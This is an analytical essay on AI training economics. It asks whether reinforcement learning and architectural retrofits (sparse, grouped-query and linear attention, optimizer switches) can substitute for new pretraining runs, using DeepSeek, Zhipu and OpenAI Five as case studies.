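A lab can go longer between pretraining runs if reinforcement learning can add abilities to a base model than if it only makes better use of the abilities the model already has, because in the second case its gains on any one base model must eventually run out.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

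pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time will probably seem unable to solve it if tested once, but it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning might raise the single-attempt rate to 50%, which would be very useful but wouldn't show that the model had learned to do something its base could not.

Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the results, because the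 researchers read the base models' reasoning on some of the hardest problems and usually found at least one valid solution.

Even on this view, post-training can improve a base model a lot before the gains run out. Across six reinforcement learning algorithms, the trained models' single-attempt scores were still more than 40 points below their base model's pass@256, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

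Yue and colleagues also found that a 7-billion-weight model distilled from R1, by training on R1's reasoning, solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each was given. A laboratory with one strong model can therefore pass some of its abilities to older or smaller base models without pretraining them again.

Later studies challenge the idea that the base model sets a firm limit. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that falling scores at high k can result from too much training, so they don't show that a model has learned nothing new. In its experiments, models solved some problems after training that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a base model with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 about 77% of the time.

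Other results are harder to explain in this way. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a small model failed every problem in a family of programming puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model of similar size to simplify logic circuits. The trained model found solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. It also applied what it had learned to a type of circuit problem that its training hadn't required it to solve.

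Both studies used artificial tasks, which let researchers control what the model has seen before. The studies show that reinforcement learning can build new strategies under favourable conditions, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

Studies of what changes inside models are also divided. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that current methods mostly strengthen reasoning paths that are already dominant early in training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also finds that most of the internal features linked to reasoning were present in the base model. But it identifies 13 features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training and a clear link by the end.

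The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model gains a new ability when it learns to combine steps it could already perform separately. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but attributes much of the effect to what accompanies it, such as search, new information or interaction with an environment. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a consensus that the outcome depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task.

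*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) uses this dependence to choose what training to do next. A developer tests whether the base model can do each step of a task separately, and whether it ever produces a complete solution.

| Separate steps | Complete solutions | What is likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Appear at least occasionally | Reinforcement learning |
| Reliable | Almost never appear | Worked examples of combining the steps, or rewards for partial progress, then reinforcement learning |
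| Missing or unreliable | Almost never appear | Mid-training or fine-tuning on the missing steps first |

In Qu's experiments, models that had mastered every step could still fail to improve, because they never produced a complete solution that training could reward. A modest number of worked examples fixed this. The experiments used three small models and artificial tasks, so the limits may be different for a frontier model.

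DeepSeek's practice fits this account. The company kept only the synthetic tool-use tasks that V3.2 could solve at least once in 100 attempts. It also partly credits V3's pretraining for R1's success. The pretraining data contained a lot of maths and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select.

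None of the remedies in the table requires starting again from random weights. But mid-training on missing skills takes longer than a round of reinforcement learning, and it becomes less practical as the number of missing skills grows. A base model that lacks a few steps in one field is a good candidate for repair, but the case for pretraining a new one is stronger when the gaps span many fields.

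## Can a new architecture be added to a model that is already trained?

In 2025, DeepSeek gave V3.2 a new attention mechanism through continued pretraining. Like Bielik's new tokenizer, this disproves the strong claim, but for a model near the frontier. It is less clear how many other changes can be added this way, and how much of their benefit they keep.

### How DeepSeek Sparse Attention works

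In ordinary (dense) attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one. A text of L tokens needs about L²/2 comparisons, so doubling its length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) adds a small component, the lightning indexer, which first scores every earlier token. The main attention then processes only the tokens with the highest scores.

According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the score of an earlier token s for the current token t is

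score(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ × ReLU(qⱼ · k).

The indexer has several heads, numbered j. Each head computes a list of numbers qⱼ and a weight wⱼ from the current token. The indexer also computes a list k from the earlier token. The product qⱼ · k is large when the two lists match well, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

Suppose there are two heads, with weights 1 and 0.5. An earlier token whose products are 3 and −2 scores 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 3, because negative products count as zero. A second token, with products of 1 and 2, scores 2, and a third, with −1 and 1, scores 0.5. If the main attention can read only two tokens, it reads the first two.

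For each token, V3.2 reads 2,048 earlier tokens, or about one in 64 near the end of a 128,000-token text. The work in the main attention then grows in proportion to the text's length instead of its square. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, but it has few heads and can use 8-bit numbers, so each score takes much less computation than a full comparison.

### Training the indexer into a finished model

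DeepSeek started from V3.1-Terminus, a later version of V3 that could already handle 128,000 tokens. A new indexer has random weights, so at first it would select tokens more or less at random and ruin the output. DeepSeek therefore trained the indexer alone first, keeping the main model's dense attention and freezing all its weights. For each token, DeepSeek added up the attention weights that all the heads gave to each earlier token, then scaled the totals to sum to 1. The indexer learned to reproduce this distribution. This stage took 1,000 steps of 16 long sequences each, or 2.1 billion tokens.

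In the second stage, DeepSeek switched on the selection and trained every parameter in the model. The main model learned to predict the next token, as usual. The indexer still learned only from the main model's attention weights, but now just for the selected tokens. This stage took 15,000 steps of 480 sequences each, or 943.7 billion tokens in total.

Together, the two stages used about 6.4% as many tokens as V3's original pretraining. Their share of the compute is harder to estimate. Longer sequences normally require more compute per token, but DSA's selection offsets much of that. In a 4,000-token sequence, the length V3 used in pretraining, dense attention reads about 2,000 earlier tokens on average, close to the 2,048 that DSA selects. The indexer adds some compute of its own. At V3's pretraining speed, the second stage would have taken about three and a half days on 2,048 chips, and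 it probably took longer. Even if it took several times as long, that would be much shorter than waiting many months for the next run.

### What the comparison with V3.1-Terminus can show

DeepSeek tested the change in September 2025 with an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, using the same post-training strategy as for V3.1-Terminus. The company found no substantial loss in performance on short or long texts. In November the two models had similar ratings on ChatbotArena, a site where people compare answers from different models. V3.2-Exp also scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long texts.

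These results suggest that V3.2-Exp was about as good as its predecessor and much cheaper to run on long texts. The sparse attention may still have caused a small loss in quality, since V3.2-Exp's additional 946 billion tokens of training could have hidden it. DeepSeek also did not train a new model with DSA from scratch on the same budget, which would be the fair test of the weak claim.

### How the old design constrained the new one

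Attention stores a key and a value for every earlier token. The key is matched against the current token, and the value carries the earlier token's information. In multi-head attention, each of the parallel heads has its own keys and values. V3 instead uses latent attention, which stores one compressed list of numbers per token and derives every head's keys and values from that list.

This mattered for DSA because chips spend a lot of time fetching stored entries from memory. For DSA to be efficient, each selected entry has to serve many heads at once. Latent attention has a mode in which all the heads share the same compressed list, and DeepSeek built DSA on that mode so that it could continue training from V3.1-Terminus. If each head had used separate entries, a selected token would have required many more fetches, which could have eliminated much of the saving.

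The existing design therefore both helped and limited the retrofit. DSA had to work with V3's compressed lists, whether or not a new design would have used them. DeepSeek could not redesign the attention as a whole until it trained V4.

### The same retrofit in other models

The Chinese company Zhipu AI has repeated the conversion with far less training. *GLM-5* (2026), its report with Tsinghua University, describes a model with 744 billion weights and 28.5 trillion training tokens. Zhipu trained it with dense latent attention through mid-training and then added DSA. The indexer's warm-up took about 2.8 billion tokens, and adapting the whole model took 20 billion. Together, these stages used about 0.08% of the model's training tokens, compared with 6.4% for DeepSeek.

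The table compares the two versions of the base model on texts of 128,000 tokens.

| Test | Dense attention | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Finding several facts, by separate questions | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Finding several values for one question | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| SQuAD (answering questions about a passage) | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several passages) | 66.3 | 63.0 |

Zhipu then fine-tuned both versions on the same examples, and they tied on training error and benchmarks. This is a cleaner comparison than DeepSeek's, because training on 23 billion extra tokens is unlikely to hide much damage. However, GLM-5 was a new base model, so Zhipu still needed a new pretraining run. The retrofit let the company add DSA at the end of a run instead of having to decide on it at the start.

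A smaller experiment shows why the second stage is needed. Zhipu added DSA to an existing model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and first trained only the indexer. The model's score at 128,000 tokens on RULER, which tests how well a model uses long texts, fell from 79.2 to 71.4. After Zhipu trained the whole model on another 150 billion tokens, that score was within 0.35 points of the original, and the scores at several shorter lengths were slightly higher than the original ones.

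Zhipu overstates the case when it calls DSA "lossless by construction". The indexer processes every earlier token, but the main attention skips the tokens that the indexer leaves out. GLM-4.7-Flash's early loss and GLM-5's lower HotpotQA score suggest that training has to make up for the missing information.

Zhipu has since changed the mechanism again. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) notes that GLM-5.2 shares one indexer across every four sparse-attention layers, which reduces the computation needed for selection.

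In *Full Attention Strikes Back*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much attention a fixed token limit would miss in retrieval heads, the minority of heads that look up distant text. In contexts averaging about 35,000 tokens, the top 2,048 tokens received only 64% of these heads' attention, the top 4,096 received 78%, and the top 16,384 received 94%. The number of earlier tokens needed ranges from one or two to thousands, depending on the question. DSA can work with a fixed limit because the model adapts to it during training, but the limit explains why switching on the selection without that training does damage.

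RTPurbo selects tokens until the selected ones should account for 90% of the attention. Only 15% of the heads, called retrieval heads, use this selection. The rest attend to the first four tokens of the text and the nearest 8,192, because they mostly used nearby text already. The researchers trained small selectors for the retrieval heads, then trained the whole model for about 600 steps to match the original model's predictions. They report almost no loss of accuracy on two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. At a million tokens, the converted model processed its input up to 9.4 times as fast as the original.

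RTPurbo suggests that developers can wait until after pretraining to add sparse attention. A laboratory could pretrain with full attention, which is well understood, and add sparse attention when it needs to serve long texts. But Zhou and colleagues tested a much smaller model than V3 or GLM-5, and the method might not need so little compute on larger models.

### Sharing and compressing keys and values

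A developer can also reduce how much attention stores. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. A model with 64 heads in 8 groups stores an eighth as much for each token as it would if every head had its own set. *TransMLA* (2025) treats multi-query attention, where all the heads share one set, as the extreme case.

Ainslie and colleagues introduced grouped-query attention in 2023, along with a way to convert existing multi-head models to it. They averaged the key matrices within each group of heads, did the same for the value matrices, and then continued training with about 5% of the original pretraining compute. Averaging loses some differences between heads, but the further training mostly makes up for it. This was one of the earliest architectural retrofits for large language models.

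Converting a model from grouped-query to latent attention requires a different method. The usual approach is to break the old key and value matrices into smaller factors, much like compressing an image by keeping only its strongest patterns. *CARE* (2026) argues that earlier methods kept the new matrices close to the old ones but didn't check how the differences affected outputs on real text. Its method preserves those outputs and gives more storage to the layers that need it most, without increasing the total. The paper reports that the converted models fully recovered their original accuracy after brief fine-tuning.

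Latent attention doesn't automatically improve a model, even in a new training run. While designing GLM-5, Zhipu found that latent attention, with 576 stored numbers per token and layer, did worse than grouped-query attention with 2,048, scoring 33.5 against 38.5 on a programming test. This was partly because the Muon optimizer updated the matrices for all the heads as one block. When Zhipu changed Muon to treat each head separately, latent attention's score rose to 36.7. A conversion that works in a model trained with one optimizer might therefore need changes in a model trained with another.

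### Replacing attention with a fixed-size memory

Linear attention is a more drastic change. Instead of keeping every earlier key and value, it adds them to a single matrix S, which serves as the memory:

S(new) = S(old) + v · kᵀ.

Here k and v are the new token's key and value. The model reads from the memory by multiplying S by the current query. S stays the same size however long the text becomes.

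For a head whose keys and values each have 128 numbers, S holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. Ordinary attention stores 256 numbers for every token, so it needs more space than S after 64 tokens. At 128,000 tokens it needs 2,000 times as much. But S mixes all the tokens together, so the model can no longer look up any one of them exactly. State-space layers such as Mamba also have a fixed-size memory, which they update by different rules, and they have the same weakness. Most recent designs are hybrids, which keep full attention in some layers.

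Developers usually begin a conversion by copying the old attention weights into the new layers. They then train each new layer to reproduce the output of the layer it replaces, and train the whole model to match the original's next-token predictions. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (Chen, Thai and colleagues, 2026) compares how many training tokens several such methods need.

| Method | Date | Training tokens |
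|---|---|---|
| Mamba-in-the-Llama | August 2024 | 20 billion |
| SMART | May 2025 | More than 7 billion |
| RAD | May 2025 | 20 billion |
| Jet-Nemotron | August 2025 | 400 billion |
| KL-guided selection | December 2025 | 25 billion |
| HALO | January 2026 | 2.3 billion |

The paper that introduced HALO reports using it to convert Qwen3 models with less than 0.01% of the original pretraining data, with performance comparable to the originals. HALO measures how much the model's recall suffers when each layer is replaced, then keeps full attention in the most important quarter of the layers.

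The low token counts make these conversions look better than they are, because short tests miss most of the damage. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) found that a model with just one full-attention layer did almost as well as the original on commonsense questions, but that scores on RULER, a long-context benchmark, kept rising with each additional full-attention layer. Linear attention therefore does well on short texts, where it saves very little.

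Zhipu measured the losses on longer texts using an older nine-billion-weight model, GLM-9B. The company converted half of the model's layers in four different ways and trained each version on another 190 billion tokens. Two versions used sliding windows, which read only the nearest few thousand tokens, and two used Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. The table gives scores at 128,000 tokens.

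| Version | RULER | RepoQA (finding code) | HELMET-ICL (learning from examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.3 | 65.8 | 77.4 |
| Sliding windows in every second layer | 44.9 | 39.3 | 63.5 |
| Sliding windows in layers chosen by a search | 69.6 | 51.2 | 74.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 64.0 | 56.2 | 74.8 |
| Simplified Gated DeltaNet | 67.0 | 58.5 | 81.8 |

The simplified version of Gated DeltaNet leaves out parts that have no counterpart in ordinary attention, so it reuses more of the old weights. It did better than the standard version on all three tests. Choosing the right layers also helped a lot. Part of the loss may come from training on sequences of only 64,000 tokens. The simplified version lost 3.6 points on RULER at that length and 8.3 at 128,000.

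Long answers are also a problem for converted models, because a small mistake enters the model's memory and affects every later token. Models that learn only from finished texts are not trained to recover from their own mistakes, and some end up repeating themselves or drifting into unrelated text.

In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) replaced 27 of the 36 attention layers in each of two trained models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, using three billion training tokens per model. During training, the converted model generates its own answers, and the original model scores every token. The answers are limited to 512 tokens at first, and the limit doubles whenever progress levels off, up to about 32,000.

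Both converted models matched the originals at finding facts in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. They recovered 83% and 93% of the originals' average scores on mathematical reasoning. The researchers compare their average scores of 68% and 72% with 21.6% for the strongest earlier conversion, but the conversions started from different models. The best earlier method kept 66% of its original model's reasoning score, so the new conversions did improve on it, but by less than the gap in raw scores.

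Larger models have needed much more training. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) describes two Ring-linear models built from base models trained on 20 trillion tokens. One conversion took 600 billion tokens and the other took a trillion (3% and 5% of the original amount), and both were followed by mid-training. The resulting models performed at least 98% as well as the originals in most categories. Nobody has shown that three billion tokens would be enough at that scale.

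Chen and colleagues say that converted hybrids typically do worse than hybrids trained from scratch. They see conversion mainly as a way for groups that can't afford a large pretraining run to test ideas. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) write that developers who start from scratch, as with the hybrid model Jamba, can set the pattern of layers in advance, while those who convert a model have to find out which of its layers can work without full attention.

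### Experts, size and tokenizers

A dense model can become a mixture of experts without any initial change in its output. The developer copies the old feed-forward part, F, into every expert. If the weights gᵢ that combine the experts' outputs sum to 1, then

Σᵢ gᵢ × F(x) = F(x).

At this point the model takes up more memory but is no more capable. The copies become useful only when further training makes them differ from one another. As with the other kinds of growth, the gains may level off if the base model was overtrained.

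Replacing a model's tokenizer can reduce how much the model has to process each time someone uses it. For example, a vocabulary that suits Polish splits Polish text into fewer tokens. The reduction starts as soon as the converted model is good enough to release.

### A model that OpenAI changed more than twenty times

OpenAI Five, the system that played the video game Dota 2, is an example of a model that its developer converted repeatedly. The 296 days on Epoch AI's list, mentioned earlier, cover the whole project, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). The model itself trained for 180 days, because the team sometimes restarted training or went back to an earlier version.

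The team often changed the network, its inputs or the rewards during this time, and the game's publisher released new versions of the game. Restarting training after every change would have been too slow, so the team developed a method they called surgery, in which they edited the weights to make the new network behave like the old one, then continued training. They could preserve the old behaviour exactly when they added an input or enlarged a layer, but only approximately for other changes.

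The OpenAI Five team performed more than twenty successful surgeries on the model over ten months, and many other attempts failed. The method let the team move the model to a new version of the game eight days before it beat the world champions.

Rerun, the agent the team later trained from scratch, used 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, about 20% of the original's 770 (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day). The paper gives the training time as two months in one place, but the dates it lists, 18 May to 12 June 2019, are less than four weeks apart.

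Rerun beat the original almost every time and was still improving when the team stopped training it. Berner and colleagues concluded that the repeatedly altered model had levelled off at a lower standard. Surgery may have left lasting damage, but Rerun also had settled rules and well-chosen training settings from the start, while the original had spent months on outdated versions of the game.

Starting again after each of twenty changes would have used about 3,000 petaflop/s-days, if each run had needed as much compute as Rerun. The run with surgeries and Rerun together used about 920. Surgery let the team find a good design with less compute, and Rerun then made better use of that design. A similar approach could make sense for language models, although OpenAI Five had only 159 million weights and learned entirely by playing a game.

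### Changing the optimizer after pretraining

A developer can switch optimizers without converting any weights, but the original optimizer affects how well later training works. Adam adjusts its step size separately for each weight, while Muon takes roughly equal steps in every direction within a weight matrix. The two produce weights with different structures, and switching between them can disturb what the model has learned.

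*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* tested switching optimizers in both directions. Switching a Muon-pretrained model to Adam caused a larger loss than the small one described earlier, from switching an Adam-pretrained model to Muon. Fine-tuning the Muon-pretrained model with Muon reduced perplexity to 71.6% of its starting value, while fine-tuning it with Adam reduced perplexity only to 73.9%. In both directions, the model that switched optimizers also needed smaller steps, which suggests that large ones were damaging its existing knowledge.

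The performance loss can be larger on some tasks. Llama 2-7B, a Meta model pretrained with Adam, scored 61.7% on a maths test after full fine-tuning with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. The two optimizers did equally well on commonsense questions. With LoRA, a method that freezes the old weights and trains only a small addition to them, both optimizers scored about 59.6% in maths. LoRA removed the gap between the optimizers, but both scores were still below full fine-tuning with Adam.

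Li and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on the effects of the original choice of optimizer, with nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. They measured how much each model learned from fine-tuning and how much it forgot. Muon always gave a lower error at the end of pretraining, but AdamW's models did better after fine-tuning beyond a certain number of tokens per weight. This threshold was lower for larger models. On one maths dataset, it was 320 tokens per weight for models with 30 million weights and 10 for models with 600 million.

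V3 had about 22 pretraining tokens per weight, so a frontier model could be well past the point where AdamW has the advantage. That is risky to assume, because V3 is more than a thousand times the size of the largest model in the study and activates only some of its weights for each token. The two studies also disagree about which optimizer to use for fine-tuning a Muon-pretrained model. Li and colleagues found that neither was consistently better.

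Switching to Muon after pretraining misses most of the saving, even if the switch works perfectly. Suppose pretraining with Adam takes 100 units of compute, all later training takes 10, and Muon achieves the same results with half the compute. Using Muon from the start would save 55 units. Switching after pretraining would save at most 5, because the laboratory has already used 100 units on pretraining.

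### Which benefits survive a conversion

The next table compares the main architectural conversions. Percentages are shares of the original model's training tokens, except for grouped-query attention, where the figure is a share of compute.

| Change | Model or method | Further training | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense to sparse attention | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 946 billion tokens (6.4%) | About equal to its predecessor |
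| Dense to sparse attention | GLM-5 | 23 billion tokens (0.08%) | About equal, with mixed results on long texts |
| Multi-head to grouped-query attention | The 2023 method | About 5% | Small loss |
| Grouped-query to latent attention | CARE | A brief fine-tune | Full recovery |
| Three-quarters of layers to linear attention | Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B | 3 billion tokens | Full retrieval to 32,000 tokens; 83% and 93% of maths scores |
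| Full to hybrid linear attention | Ring-linear | 0.6 to 1 trillion tokens (3% to 5%) | Over 98% in most categories |

The conversions that need the least training change how a model finds or stores information that it already computes. They include sparse, grouped-query and latent attention. Their main benefit is making the model cheaper to run, so a model converted after pretraining can get nearly all of it. A developer therefore has little reason to wait for a new pretraining run, at least for sparse attention. Linear attention also makes a model cheaper to run, but it discards information that the old layers relied on, so the conversion needs either careful training or a lot of it.

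Techniques meant to make pretraining more efficient lose most of their benefit when they are added to a model by conversion. Optimizers are the clearest example, and the same is true of number formats that need less compute for training and methods that help a model learn more from each token. No known conversion can recover compute that a laboratory has already used, so the laboratory can get the full saving only in its next pretraining run.

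Larger redesigns are harder to judge because they combine several changes. To turn V3 into V4-Pro, DeepSeek would have had to change the experts, the residual connections and the attention. Each change seems plausible on its own, but there appears to be no published example of all three being made to a trained model of that size. Even if the converted model worked, most of its weights would have been trained with the old optimizer.

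## Did techniques in practice wait for the next run?

DeepSeek offers the best test because it reports which of its models share a base and which techniques each base uses. It released V3 in December 2024 and V4, its next base model trained from scratch, in April 2026. In the 16 months between, it built R1, V3.1 and V3.2 on V3's base. If DeepSeek's design freezes were also 16 months apart, a technique finished at a random time would have waited eight months on average.

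V4 introduced three major changes at once: compressed attention, manifold-constrained hyper-connections and the Muon optimizer. Finished techniques may have been waiting for the next run. The three could also have become ready at about the same time, or DeepSeek could have delayed the run until the last of them worked. The history of each technique helps distinguish these possibilities.

### What V4 changed

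V3.2's sparse attention reads only a small selection of earlier tokens, but it still stores an entry for every token, and its indexer scores them all. In V4, DeepSeek compresses the entries first, in two ways that mostly alternate from layer to layer. Compressed sparse attention merges every four tokens into one entry, and an indexer selects 1,024 of these entries for V4-Pro to read. Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry, and the model reads all of these entries. Both kinds of layer also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

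In a text of a million tokens, the first kind of layer has 250,000 entries and reads about one in 244 of them. The second kind has about 7,800 entries. At that length, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 and 10% as much storage for keys and values, even though V4-Pro has more active weights.

Hyper-connections replace the single list of numbers that passes from layer to layer with several parallel lists, four in V4's case. Zhu and colleagues proposed them in 2024. If X stands for the lists and F for the layer, the update is

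X(next) = B·X + C·F(A·X).

A blends the lists into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among the lists, and B mixes the lists together. The model learns all three. The layer needs no extra computation because its input is the same size as before.

Muon, as noted earlier, adjusts a weight matrix about equally in every direction. It takes the gradient, which gives the changes that would reduce the error fastest, and sets the strength of each of the gradient's independent directions to about 1. DeepSeek does this in ten steps. In each of the first eight, a strength s becomes

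3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵.

A strength of 0.1 rises to 0.34 after one step and 0.99 after two. These steps leave the strengths scattered around 1, so the last two steps use gentler coefficients, which raise a strength of 0.7 to 0.97 and then to 1.00.

| Technique | First publication | Validation at larger scale | Adoption by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2024 | February 2025, with 16 billion weights | V4, April 2026 |
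| Hyper-connections | 2024 | December 2025, in a modified form, with 27 billion weights | V4, April 2026 |
| Compressed attention | April 2026 | V4 itself | V4, April 2026 |

The adoption lag is at least 16 months for Muon and hyper-connections. It is zero for compressed attention, but that figure is misleading because DeepSeek developed the technique privately and published it with the finished model. Nobody outside the company knows how long the design had been ready.

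### Why hyper-connections took so long

Hyper-connections have a weakness in B, because each layer multiplies the lists by its own version of B and the effects compound. If every multiplication strengthened the signal by 10%, the signal would grow about 300-fold over 60 layers. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that B could amplify signals up to about 3,000-fold in a test model with 27 billion weights. Around step 12,000 of training, the model's prediction error jumped and its gradients became unstable.

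The DeepSeek researchers solved the problem by restricting B. In manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), B has no negative entries, and every row and column sums to 1. Each new list is then a weighted average of the old ones, and the sum of the lists stays the same. Suppose two lists each hold one number, 6 and 2, and the rows of B are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). Mixing in the first layer gives 5 and 3, mixing in the second gives 4.5 and 3.5, and the total remains 8.

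The method keeps B close to this form with a 1967 algorithm that rescales B's rows and columns in turn, for 20 rounds. The result is approximate, but it reduced the largest amplification in the 27-billion-weight model to about 1.6.

The original version did work to some extent. The table compares three versions of the test model.

| Test | Ordinary connections | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
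| BBH (varied reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

Despite the jump in error, the model with unrestricted hyper-connections beat the ordinary one on all eight benchmarks in the study. A developer could reasonably have used hyper-connections in a mid-sized model. But a similar jump in a run of 33 trillion tokens would be far more expensive, and DeepSeek says training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers.

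Speed was another obstacle. With four lists, the original method reads about ten times as much data from memory at each residual connection as an ordinary model does, and sends four times as much between groups of chips. Xie and colleagues cut the added training time to 6.7% by combining operations and recalculating some values instead of storing them. Much of the time between 2024 and V4 therefore went into making hyper-connections stable and fast enough to use.

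DeepSeek probably decided to use the method before the mHC paper came out in December 2025. If pretraining took three months and post-training and release took two, as in the earlier examples, DeepSeek froze V4's design around November 2025. The freeze may have been earlier, because V4-Pro's pretraining would have taken more than five months on a cluster like V3's.

The paper also refers to large-scale training that DeepSeek had already done in-house, and it uses V4's settings of four lists and 20 rescalings. Anyone who used the paper's date as the end of validation would conclude that mHC became ready after V4's design was frozen.

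### How long Muon may have waited

Muon was further along by early 2025. In *Muon optimizer*, Jordan claims more than 30% better use of training data with less than 3% extra time, and links to a comparison on a model with 124 million weights. A model that size is tiny by current standards, and many methods that help small models fail on larger ones.

In February 2025, Liu, Su and colleagues closed part of the gap with *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*. They added weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights slightly so that they don't grow too large, and adjusted the update size for different parameters. They then trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, on 5.7 trillion tokens. In their scaling experiments, Muon matched AdamW with about half the compute. DeepSeek adopted both fixes for V4, so February 2025 is a fairer starting point than 2024 for measuring the delay.

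With V4's freeze in November 2025, there were nine months in which Muon could have been ready and waiting. The actual wait depends on what evidence DeepSeek required:

| Event that satisfied DeepSeek | Date | Wait until November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonlight | February 2025 | 9 months |
| Kimi K2, a much larger model trained with Muon | July 2025 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek's own final tests | Possibly just before the freeze | Close to zero |

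DeepSeek hasn't published its own tests of Muon, so it's unclear which row is right. An earlier freeze would shorten the first two waits. DeepSeek must have frozen V3's design by about October 2024, which was too early to use the improved version of Muon.

V4-Flash, the smaller model that DeepSeek trained alongside V4-Pro, gives a rough idea of how much V4's changes improved efficiency. Judging by its active weights and training tokens, its pretraining took about three-quarters as much compute as V3's, but its base model scored higher than V3.2's on 17 of 24 benchmarks. It did worse on some others, scoring 56.8 against 63.9 on one programming test. Better data also contributed to the gains, and DeepSeek hasn't published tests that remove one change at a time, so Muon's share is unknown.

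V4 also uses an older technique whose delay wasn't caused by waiting for a new run. Most of V4's expert layers use learned routing to assign each token to experts, but the first three use a fixed formula based on the token's identity. Roller and colleagues published this method, called hash routing, in 2021. DeepSeek could have used it in V3 but chose ordinary feed-forward layers for the first few blocks. The five-year lag must therefore have had another cause, such as doubts about the method or a lack of interest in it.

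### What changed during the run, and what DeepSeek left for later

DeepSeek planned some changes to V4, such as the switch from dense to sparse attention, and made others in response to problems during training. The prediction error sometimes jumped. DeepSeek could go back to an earlier saved version of the model, but the jumps returned. It traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, and the router, which assigns tokens to experts, seemed to make these values worse.

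One remedy, which DeepSeek calls Anticipatory Routing, was to have the router use slightly older weights than the rest of the model, so that the two no longer changed in step. This slows training by about 20% while it is active, so the software turns it on only after a jump in the error and turns it off later. DeepSeek also limited the size of some values inside the expert layers throughout training. It says that both methods work but that it doesn't fully understand why.

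DeepSeek doesn't say exactly when it devised Anticipatory Routing, but it describes the method as a response to instability during training. If the instability arose during V4's final run, DeepSeek used the technique without waiting for the next run. But the technique changes only the training procedure, not the model's architecture. DeepSeek's report doesn't mention adding any published architecture or optimizer to V4 after its run had started.

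Engram is a technique that may have missed the freeze. Cheng and colleagues described it in January 2026 in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. It lets a language model look up stored entries in a large table instead of calculating everything in its layers. V4's report cites the paper when it lists "more sparse embedding modules" among the ideas DeepSeek plans to explore.

The Engram paper is dated about two months after V4's assumed freeze. DeepSeek must have known about Engram earlier, because several of the same people appear to have worked on it and mHC. The company doesn't say that Engram was ready and had to wait, and a plan to explore it suggests that some questions were still open. If the next base model comes 16 months after V4, Engram could first appear in August 2027, 19 months after its publication. DeepSeek might be able to add it sooner by attaching a table that has no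 effect at first and training the model to use it.

The schedule can also delay simplifications. DeepSeek says it kept many partly tested components in V4 "to minimize risk", which made the architecture complicated. It says it wants to reduce future models to the essential parts. Identifying the unnecessary parts takes more experiments, and removing them from a trained model could require a conversion or a new run.

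### Muon at other laboratories

We can't separate the run schedule from other causes of delay using DeepSeek's history alone. Following one technique across several laboratories gives a better comparison. According to PyTorch, a widely used software project for training models, Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon for Kimi K2, and Zhipu AI used Muon to pretrain GLM-4.5 and GLM-5.

| Model | Developer | Release | Time since Liu and colleagues' paper | First new base since that paper? |
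|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 5 months | Probably, apart from small test models |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | July 2025 | 5 months | Probably |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 14 months | Yes, among released models |

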